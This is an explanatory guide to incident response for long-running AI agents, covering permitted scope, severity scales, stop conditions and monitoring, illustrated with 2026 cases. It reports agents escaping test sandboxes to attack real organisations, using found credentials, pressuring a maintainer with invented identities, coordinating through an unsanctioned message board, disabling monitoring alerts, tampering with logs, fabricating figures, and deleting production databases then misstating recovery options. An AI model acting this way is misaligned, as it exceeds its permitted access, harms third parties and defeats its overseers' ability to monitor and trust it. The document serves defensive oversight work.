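# Incident response for AI agents in evaluation and deployment: stop conditions, accountable owners, credential rotation and notification

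## Why a long-running agent needs its own incident plan

A long-horizon agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for hours or days, without a person approving each step. Its tools might be a web browser, a command line or a company's file store. The model picks an action, receives the result and picks the next action, until it finishes the task or someone ends it. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to finish. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and sets its task, tools and permissions, whether or not it built the model. For example, an insurer that uses a purchased agent on its claims files is an operator, and so is a government institute that tests another organisation's model.

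An agent can do very little without credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that computer systems accept as proof that the holder may enter. It can do whatever its credentials allow, which is often more than the task needs. A careful operator therefore writes down a permitted scope for each run, listing the systems, data and actions that the agent may touch. An incident plan covers what to do when an agent acts outside that scope. Because nobody approves the individual steps, there may be nobody watching when this happens, and the first person to notice may work for a different organisation.

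### Evaluation and deployment

In deployment, an agent does real work for its operator or the operator's customers, and the developer's safeguards run alongside the model. These include monitoring for misuse and classifiers, which are separate filters that recognise and block dangerous activity. In evaluation, somebody gives the agent tasks to find out what the model can do.

Tests of hacking ability are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide secret information on a machine in a simulated network and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The testers commonly switch off the classifiers first, because a filter that stopped the model partway would hide the ability they want to measure. The developer then uses the result to decide which safeguards the released model needs. The reasoning is sound, but it makes safety during the test depend mostly on how well the environment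 is contained. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), testing without the release safeguards is safe only if the operator has properly contained the evaluation.

Turning off a model's safeguards usually leaves its safety training in place. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, removed the classifiers and monitoring in the runs it describes but kept that training. OpenAI's test configuration lacked its deployed cyber safeguards, its system prompts (the standing instructions given to a released model) and its automatic review of actions.

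Developers also use evaluation partners, outside organisations that build or run model tests for them. The two organisations then share a run, and each can easily assume the other has checked the network.

### The conventional incident cycle

Security teams already have a routine for incidents, and most of it carries over to agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets it out in two documents. The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2024) sorts an organisation's security work into six Functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025), the third revision of NIST Special Publication 800-61, applies these Functions to incidents.

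An event is any observable occurrence that involves computing equipment, such as a login or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks the law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy. Most events are harmless, and much of the work of incident response is identifying the ones that aren't.

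The cycle starts well before any incident. Under Govern, Identify and Protect, an organisation writes its incident policy, works out which systems and suppliers it depends on, and puts safeguards in place. Nelson and colleagues expect the policy to cover roles and authority, including which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. The next stage is detection, in which staff and software watch networks, accounts and machines for unusual activity, analyse what they find, and declare an incident when it meets criteria set in advance.

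The next step is containment, in which responders keep the incident from spreading before they fully know its cause. Eradication is a separate step in which security teams remove the cause by deleting malicious software, disabling hijacked accounts and closing the weakness that let the intruder in. Recovery restores the affected systems to normal work.

The 2012 edition of the guide drew incident response as a circle, with a review at the end that fed into the next round of preparation. That suited a time when incidents were rare and a separate team could usually handle one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues want lessons shared as soon as someone learns them.

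NIST explicitly includes artificial intelligence systems among the technologies that the Framework covers, so conventional practice does include AI. Both documents deliberately leave out the detail. NIST describes outcomes and lets each organisation decide how to achieve them. Nelson and colleagues no longer try to give instructions for each response activity, reasoning that technology changes too fast for a fixed document to keep up. Each organisation therefore has to write its own procedures, and will do so with some picture of an incident in mind. The guide's seven example incidents all begin with an attacker.

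### The cases of 2026

Four cases from 2026 don't fit that picture. In the first to become public, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment in July and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running on two models that were being tested for hacking ability. The most serious activity took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 production workers of Hugging Face's dataset service, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI had been investigating alerts about agents inside its own network since 27 June, but didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July.

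OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the intrusion on 21 July. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three incidents and, in August, a fourth. Anthropic was the operator, and its evaluation partner Irregular had built the exercises. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and it attacked real organisations. In the most serious of the first three incidents, Claude took credentials from one company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. The fourth incident happened in January, and the earliest of the others in April. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

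The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running models built by Anthropic and OpenAI, with internet access deliberately on and classifiers deliberately off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security team raised the alarm after general network monitoring showed unusual data transfers leaving a test system. AISI had no monitoring specific to the evaluation.

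The fourth case happened before most of the others but came to light later. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents that the government tabled in parliament in November, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions" of runs. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, learned of the incident from OpenAI. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact "relatively minor".

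### Where the conventional picture fails

Conventional responders look for outsiders but also allow for malicious insiders, whom Nelson and colleagues provide for in several places. An agent is neither, because its operator started it, gave it the task and supplied the tools. NIST's definition of an incident still applies, since it includes violations of an acceptable-use policy and doesn't require an attacker. But an incident is hard to recognize when the assigned task is to hack something, because an alert about hacking looks like the task going to plan. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to a cyber evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

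When the intruder is the operator's own agent, the operator can end the run and read the agent's written reasoning, which isn't available with a human intruder. But responders should be cautious about trusting that reasoning. In July, Anthropic took its models' reasoning largely at face value and concluded that they had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew that claim in its later assessment of all four incidents. Its researchers had edited the evidence shown to Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful package, and rerun the model from points in the middle of the incident. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let the task continue. A transcript in which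 an agent writes that it "thought it was a simulation" therefore doesn't establish what the agent believed, and responders should grade the incident by what the agent touched.

A conventional plan also assumes that the organisation holding it is the victim. It covers protecting the organisation's systems and notifying its customers and regulators of its losses. There are exceptions to this focus. Nelson and colleagues, for example, recommend a channel through which outsiders can report that a machine inside the organisation is attacking theirs. Such a channel helps only if the outsiders have noticed the problem. Two of Anthropic's victims hadn't, and Services Australia learned from an agent's operator that the agent had entered its portal. The operator of an agent is therefore largely responsible for finding the affected third parties, meaning the people and organisations outside the operator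 whose systems, data or accounts the agent touched.

OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face shows how strong the habit is. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Its own agents had carried out the intrusion. (OpenAI was a victim as well, in a sense: agents had also broken into parts of its internal research infrastructure, and that was what eventually set off the alert.)

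An agent's misuse of credentials can also be hard to spot in login records. Nelson and colleagues recommend watching logins for unauthorised use, but a valid login from an expected account normally counts as a sign that all is well. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for fetching software packages, and the agents also used it to leave messages for one another, without exploiting any security flaw. A login record would have shown an approved account on an approved system. The agents also picked up credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet. One agent found 14 belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them where other agents could take them. When an agent uses such a credential, the service sees what looks like one of its own users. The agent's operator never issued the credential, so it won't appear on any list the operator keeps.

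The last assumption is that responders have hours to spend. It underlies the choice that Nelson and colleagues describe between restoring service quickly and letting an attacker continue for a while to learn more. They warn that the second course is dangerous. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour before the registry's automatic checks removed it. By then, fifteen systems had run it, and the agent had used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. No human team would reliably assemble in that time. Conventional practice partly addresses this, since Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security software carry out some containment automatically.

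Machine speed doesn't explain everything, though. In most of these cases, the operator lost far more time before the first useful alert than after it. Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone reading along to step in. AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier.

### How much the cases can show

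None of the four cases comes from ordinary deployment. Three arose in cyber evaluations, where the operator had told the model to attack a target and had removed the filters that would normally block this. The Medicare case is the nearest to everyday use, since the agent was only looking up statistics, but OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places it within internal training and evaluation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated this to Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

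These counts can't be used to estimate the rate for anyone else's agents. AISI saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 per cent. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking, and found its four known incidents and nothing else as severe. The two rates differ by several orders of magnitude because they count different things in different populations. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Rates vary by model too. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions but only 43 of the 122 runs. In Anthropic's simulated replica of the package incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, though Anthropic is unsure how well the replica predicts real-world behaviour.

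Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack, and AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic also tested its release safeguards against the three incidents it has studied in depth. The classifiers on one current model would have blocked all three, and those in a product that lets Claude work without step-by-step approval would have blocked two. Anthropic was testing its own product with the benefit of hindsight, and the safeguard that an everyday operator is most likely to rely on would still have missed one of the three incidents.

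So an operator running a purchased agent with all its safeguards on probably faces much less risk than these cases suggest, though nobody can yet say how much less. The cases are more useful as records of how people responded. Staff can explain away an alert, and a victim can be unaware of the incident, whether or not a classifier was running. Those failures could happen at any organisation that lets agents work unattended, and a written plan can help address them.

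The plan has to settle four things before launch.

1. When the agents stop. A stop condition is an observable event that, by a rule written before launch, pauses or ends a run.
2. Who decides, and who answers for the decision. The accountable owner is the named person who answers for an agent's operation and has the authority to stop it. The incident lead directs the response while an incident is open, and may be somebody else.
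3. How to deal with the credentials. Revocation makes a credential stop working. Rotation replaces it with a new one and revokes the old. The plan has to cover the credentials that the operator issued and those that an agent picked up along the way.
4. Whom to tell, and how soon. The list starts with the affected third parties and goes on to the model's developer, any evaluation partner, and the authorities.

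## Setting the permitted scope and the severity levels

The operator has to write the permitted scope and the severity levels before the run starts. In a hacking test, for example, the scope specifies which machines the agent may scan. Without it, responders can learn little from an alert that the agent is scanning a network. The severity levels determine how quickly people react when an agent goes beyond the scope.

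### What the scope covers

A permitted scope should cover targets, actions, network boundaries, data, spending and contact with real people. For an insurer's claims agent, it might read like this:

- Targets: You should work only on the claims listed in the file for this run.
- Actions: You may read claims and draft letters. You should not send a letter, change a record or approve a payment.
- Network: You should connect only to the claims archive and the price database. You should not access the internet.
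- Data: You should not copy names or medical details out of the claims archive.
- Spending: You should not buy anything, start a free trial or look for money to pay for a service.
- People: You should not contact anyone outside the claims team, open an account or pose as a person.

A last line should cover what the agent does if it gets stuck, for example "If you can't finish within these limits, stop and report why."

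Most of these lines cover things that agents did in 2026. Targets need exact addresses because a name can match more than one target. In one of the evaluations that Anthropic reviewed in July, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one online and attacked it instead. The spending line matters even for an agent with no money. When Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email account, it tried several ways of getting funds to pay for one, all of which failed.

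The scope needs a separate line for actions because access to a tool doesn't settle what the agent is allowed to do with it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. The agent's login may well let it do both.

The data line should cover where the agent may put data as well as what it may read. In September OpenAI published six further cases of unexpected behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes one in which a user asked for a source for an answer about lake sizes. The model had worked out the answer itself, so it uploaded its file to the internet to cite it, and didn't tell the user.

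The best current guidance on network scope is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is their term for the most advanced AI systems. In this voluntary guidance, the agencies recommend a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, with all traffic passing through a gateway that the operator monitors. They also recommend defining the boundaries for each agent, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This is sensible because a single scope for a group of agents would have to be wide enough for the one that needs the most access.

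A long task will produce situations that the scope doesn't list. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits, so an agent can cause one by breaking an unwritten rule. Responders would then have to agree on what the rule was while the agent was still running. It's easier to say in the scope that anything not listed is out of bounds.

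### Why boundaries should be instructions

The prompts in Anthropic's July disclosure described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information. When Claude found that it could reach the internet, it had no instruction to stay off it, and it had a reason to treat whatever it found there as part of the exercise.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks evaluation partners to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If someone has misconfigured the network so that the agent can reach the internet, the first wording still prohibits access, while the second is false and leaves the agent without a rule.

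AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, but it gave them no rule limiting the access to that purpose and didn't tell them what was forbidden online. It also didn't tell them to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping. AISI explains that the need for such instructions hadn't been clear with models trained to behave as their developers intend.

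Anthropic thinks, in hindsight, that Claude probably wouldn't have gone online at all if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the hacking evaluation with the standing instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product. The instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds. The models' tendency to break into out-of-scope systems fell to less than 1 per cent of its level with OpenAI's sparser research prompts. Because the experiment changed the software and the instructions together, it can't show how much the wording contributed.

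Agents sometimes break clear instructions. In another case that ITPro describes, agents shared files through a public website although the task allowed only local files. An operator therefore needs to back each rule in the scope with a technical limit where possible, such as a blocked connection or a credential that opens only one folder. The written rule is still useful when an agent ignores it, because a monitor or responder can compare the agent's actions with it.

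### Checks before launch

Anthropic's August requirements include the permitted scope in a longer series of checks. Anthropic follows these requirements internally and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. They don't apply to customers using a model with its safeguards on, though those customers could adopt most of them with little effort.

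The partner starts by verifying that the evaluation is isolated. By default, a cyber evaluation runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic wants partners to repeat this check before every evaluation, because configurations change and people make mistakes. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, although none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

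Next, the partner tests the sandbox under close supervision. The model that will take the evaluation examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. NIST, NSA and CISA add that operators should use AI systems for such tests only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems.

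Anthropic recommends testing at length, because partners sometimes repeat an evaluation hundreds or thousands of times. Suppose each run independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a particular weakness. Ten trial runs would have about a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, but an evaluation of 1,000 runs would have a 63 per cent chance. A short trial that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the sandbox will contain the agent.

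The third requirement is to confirm that the task can be solved. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish. In May, for example, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task that depended on linked files it couldn't open. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution and then tried to break into an internal service to get internet access.

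OpenAI later measured how far this pattern went in ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. For 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, no model had ever produced a correct answer. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

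These figures don't prove that impossibility caused the behaviour. A task that no model has solved may still be solvable, although ExploitGym's creators have said that some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they worked, and hard tasks probably keep them working longer. At AISI, misconfigured prompts led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope, but AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. Checking that a task is solvable therefore removes only one of the reasons an agent might go out of bounds.

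Evaluators need hard tasks to measure the newest models, so they can't drop every unsolved one. Anthropic requires only that a task be solvable in principle. A person who knows the answer can show this by completing the task in the same sandbox, under the same limits as the agent. The check is worth doing for office work too, at least to confirm that the agent can open the sources its task depends on. ITPro reports that one OpenAI model, asked to find some earnings figures, searched for exposed access keys and used them without authorisation, then made the figures up when it still couldn't get them.

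The partner states the scope only after that. Every prompt must set out the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries, including what is out of bounds. An operator working outside a test range should also cover data, spending and contact with people.

The last requirement is to monitor the run against that scope. The monitor can be another model or a set of fixed rules, but the partner has to give it the scope. It continuously checks the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and if the agent goes out of scope, it alerts a person and ends the exercise. AISI's general network monitoring could detect only traffic that would look unusual on any system. Without the scope, a monitor cannot identify an ordinary-looking message to a software maintainer as a violation.

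The US agencies recommend doing a structured risk assessment before launch and starting the run only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the result, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

### Grading attempts as well as damage

Conventional responders rank incidents largely by damage. The 2012 edition of NIST's incident guide had them weigh the effects on the organisation's services and information, and the effort needed to recover. It also had them consider the effects likely to follow if nobody contained the incident.

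OpenAI plans to grade agent incidents by behaviour. Its proposed triggers for escalation include attempting to circumvent boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and circumventing a third party's security controls. An agent can do any of these without causing damage. OpenAI was still developing the framework when it published its technical report in August, and had not yet defined the response for each level.

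Grading severity by behaviour makes sense for agents, because the damage from an attempt depends partly on luck and on other people's defences. AISI treated its incident as serious although it found no resulting harm, noting that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. If the maintainer who refused the malicious code had been busy that day, the same behaviour could have done much more damage.

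Responders also have to choose a severity level before they know the extent of the damage. Anthropic needed transcripts to learn what its models had taken, so a scale based on known damage would have put its incidents near the bottom on the first day.

Repetition also matters, because an operator may run the same task hundreds of times, and a later run can succeed where an earlier one failed. The agent with the impossible spreadsheet task failed to get internet access on 8 May. By 26 May, other agents had managed it through the same internal service, partly with information that agents had left for one another. The first attempt would have been trivial if graded by damage, but it came about nine weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. A stronger response in May would have given OpenAI an early reason to look at how agents were using that service, though it might not have prevented the intrusion,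 since the agents exploited a different weakness in July.

An attempt can also damage the operator's ability to detect the next one. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts in a system for monitoring its models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that no outside party was affected. The incident still deserves a high severity level, because once agents have changed the alerts, staff can't assume that an absence of alerts means the agents are behaving well.

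### A four-level scale

NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to set up severity scoring for incidents and near-misses, but they list severity scores among the areas for future work. For now, each operator has to write its own scale. A workable one could look like this:

| Level | Observable example | First action | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network filter blocks one request to a site outside the scope, and the agent returns to its task | Record it automatically and let the run continue | Next working day |
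| 2 | The agent uploads a harmless working file to a public website without permission | Pause the run and check what data has left | 4 hours |
| 3 | The agent tries to get round a network limit, turns off an alert, or exchanges messages with other runs through a channel that nobody gave it | Pause every run that shares the environment and page a responder | 30 minutes, day or night |
| 4 | The agent uses a credential it found online, or submits malicious code to somebody else's project, even if the owner rejects it | Stop all related runs automatically, cut their network access and call the incident lead | 15 minutes, day or night |

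The response time runs from the alert until a person takes charge. Fifteen minutes is demanding but realistic for a large developer. When a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A 15-minute limit is also short enough to make a difference, given that Claude Mythos 5's harmful package was online for about an hour. A small operator with nobody on call at night can't meet that limit and should leave the automatic stop in place until someone arrives.

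The examples all describe what responders can see in a log, and leave out the agent's beliefs, its intentions and the cause of its actions. NIST, NSA and CISA don't count an action as a control incident if an attacker caused it, for instance by planting instructions in a document the agent read. That distinction matters for the later investigation, but responders may not know in the first few minutes whether there was an attacker, and their first action is the same either way.

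If an event seems to fit two levels, responders should use the higher one until whoever has authority to grade it decides otherwise. Repetition should also raise the level. One blocked request is probably a mistake, but if the agent keeps trying different ways past the filter, the event belongs at level 3. On this scale, OpenAI's alert of 27 June was at least a level 3, because its responders had found agents using an internal service as a message board. The Medicare case was a level 4 because the agent retrieved non-public data from another organisation's system, even though the impact turned out to be small.

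Publication needs a separate scale from incident response. OpenAI's reporting framework sorts cases by how much investigation they still need, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, and sets no fixed timetable for complex ones. That is reasonable for public reports, but using the same scale for response would leave some of the worst incidents without a fixed deadline.

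### The risk of too many alerts

Such broad definitions could flood responders with alerts. Agents often try things that don't work, and people who receive hundreds of alerts a day start dismissing them. Something similar has happened at Anthropic. By spring 2026, problems in its training environments were arising faster than it could filter or fix them, and a person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment. Anthropic found that in some cases reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

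Software can record an event without alerting anyone immediately. At level 1, it writes a log entry, and a person reads a batch of entries the next day. Eurasia Review suggests that a near-miss record should contain the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Responders can also treat connected actions as one incident. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI reported came from one sustained effort by a single agent and needed only one response.

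Software can also do much of the sorting at the higher levels. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's monitoring begins with a lightweight screen that deliberately tolerates false alarms. A second model reviews what the screen flags, and an investigating agent then examines the suspicious cases in context. For example, the agent can look up an evaluation's purpose to help distinguish permitted from unpermitted hacking. Advanced training runs skip the screen and go straight to the reviewing model.

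OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the July incident. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. The test measured speed, and OpenAI already knew what it was looking for. A monitor that paged people constantly could have raised the alert just as early, so an operator should also track how many of its level 3 and level 4 alerts turn out to be real.

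If too many alerts are false, the operator should check the task and the scope before raising the threshold. Agents that keep testing the same boundary may need a file that somebody forgot to provide, or may be working on a task with no solution. Fixing these problems reduces the number of alerts without hiding the next serious one.

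## Writing the stop conditions

A stop condition determines what happens to the run while people are responding to an alert, or if nobody responds. If the operator hasn't written one, an on-call engineer with little idea of what the agent is doing has to decide whether to throw away an expensive run.

### The parts of a stop condition

"Stop the agent if it behaves suspiciously" isn't a stop condition, because two responders could read the same log and disagree about whether it applies. A usable one has six parts:

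- The observable event is something that shows up in a record, such as a request to a blocked website.
- The detector is the software or person looking for the event.
- The threshold is how much of it there has to be, for example one request or five in an hour.
- The action is what happens to the run when the event reaches the threshold.
- The time limit is how long people have to review the event.
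- The default is what happens if nobody answers within that time.

The detector needs a log that the agent can't edit. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that the graders and monitors ultimately received.

Stop conditions come in three kinds. A block refuses an action before it happens, and the run may continue. Automatic termination ends the run without waiting for a person. A pause freezes the run until somebody has reviewed it. The insurer with the claims agent might write one of each:

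| Part | Block | Automatic termination | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent asks to delete a claim file | The agent reaches the internet | The agent requests sites outside its scope |
| Detector | The archive's access control | The network gateway | A monitoring model that has the written scope |
| Threshold | Any request | One connection | Five requests in an hour |
| Action | Refuse, and ask the claims manager | End the run and cut its network access | Pause every run in the environment and page a responder |
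| Time limit | Next working day | A person takes charge within 15 minutes | 30 minutes to show that the agent is within its scope |
| Default | The file stays, and the agent works on other claims | The run stays ended | The paused runs end |

The choice between termination, a pause and a block depends mostly on the consequences of a mistake. A mistaken termination throws away the agent's work, so termination suits events that rarely have an innocent explanation. A pause suits ambiguous events, provided that no serious harm can happen before the alert reaches a person. A block suits actions that nobody can undo.

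### When only a block is fast enough

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When it found a mismatched credential, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single deletion request. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

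The volume held both the live database and its backups. Crane contacted Railway within 10 minutes, but the data was already gone. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway agrees about how the deletion happened. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, so the lasting harm was smaller than Crane feared when he wrote his post.

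No pause or termination could have prevented this, because both work only after the detector has flagged a problem. The agent's written rules against destructive commands didn't prevent it either. Crane argues that the service that carries out the command has to require a confirmation the agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. The protection also has to cover every route to the action. Railway had built safeguards into its dashboard, but the agent bypassed them by using an older interface.

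To remedy this, Railway gave software requests the same 48-hour delay. A delay is often better than a block because the agent can keep working and nobody has to approve each deletion in advance. It also leaves time for slower kinds of stop to work, so Crane's message after 10 minutes would have been early enough.

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit similarly deleted a production database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nobody was supposed to change the software, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent also disregarded an instruction to show him all proposed changes first. The agent then told him he couldn't roll the database back, but he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). Operators should therefore work out for themselves, before launch, which actions they can reverse. Replit responded by automatically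 separating development databases from production ones and adding a planning-only mode for the agent.

Actions that need a block or delay usually include deleting data or backups, publishing code, sending messages to outsiders, moving money and changing who has access to a system. For any other action, the operator can check whether staff could still reverse it after the longest wait the plan allows for a human answer. Blocking every action would swamp staff with requests, although it would be safer in theory.

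### The decision of 27 June

OpenAI's response to its first alert shows what can happen when staff have no written rule to apply. On 26 June, agents in a hacking evaluation took administrator control of the internal service that supplied them with software packages. The next day, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning machines on the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that they also found the agents using the package service to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call response staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped, and it continued.

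Heavy use by the agents brought the service down late on 4 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised account and evidence of administrator-level control. They opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. This response came eight days after the first alert, and only after an outage. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day.

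The investigation on 27 June was quick and largely accurate. Responders found the source of the activity, and the on-call staff seem to have treated that as a reason to let it continue. But agents in an authorised evaluation can still do things that nobody authorised. OpenAI had provided the service for fetching packages. If staff had had to check the agents' actions against a written scope, the message board alone would have been reason enough to stop the run.

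Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about it or its significance. A rule tied to an observable event would have stopped the run even though nobody senior understood what the event meant.

Stopping the run might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, partly because OpenAI had trained the main model involved while agents had access to the earlier message board. But stopping it on 27 June would have given OpenAI two weeks to investigate before the most serious activity began. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

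### The 30-minute rule

In August OpenAI announced a rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue. Its monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts, such as those for violating a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive. The rule covers training runs as well as evaluations, according to Fortune (2026).

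Under this rule, the alert of 27 June should have led to a pause, though that depends on what "false positive" means. It could mean that the detector made a mistake, or that the detector was right and the activity was acceptable. On 27 June the detector was right, and staff judged that the evaluation could go on. SiliconANGLE describes the test as whether staff can rule out malicious behaviour. That would be even easier to satisfy, because the agents were trying to solve their assigned tasks and a responder could honestly have ruled out malice. An operator that adopts the rule should define a false positive as activity within the permitted scope.

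The two half-hours also add up to an hour. That would have been much better than eight days, and the rule can limit a slow intrusion such as the one at Hugging Face, where agents spent days expanding their access. But Claude Mythos 5's harmful package was online for about an hour, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. For harm that fast, the operator needs blocks as well.

When OpenAI published its technical report in late August, it was still working on infrastructure to terminate evaluations by default if paged staff didn't respond within a short period. Without this, a run continues if the responder is asleep or the pager fails. A small operator can build a basic version with a timer that starts when the page is sent and ends the run unless a named person cancels it.

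### Stopping before a person has looked

After its July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Because the run has already stopped by the time a person reviews it, a slow response delays the operator but doesn't give the agent more time to act.

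Ending the run suits evaluations, because the operator can usually repeat one stopped by mistake. It would be riskier for an agent halfway through paying a company's staff, because some people could be left unpaid. Pausing the agent is usually better in that case, though the operator would still need to block any individual payment that looked wrong.

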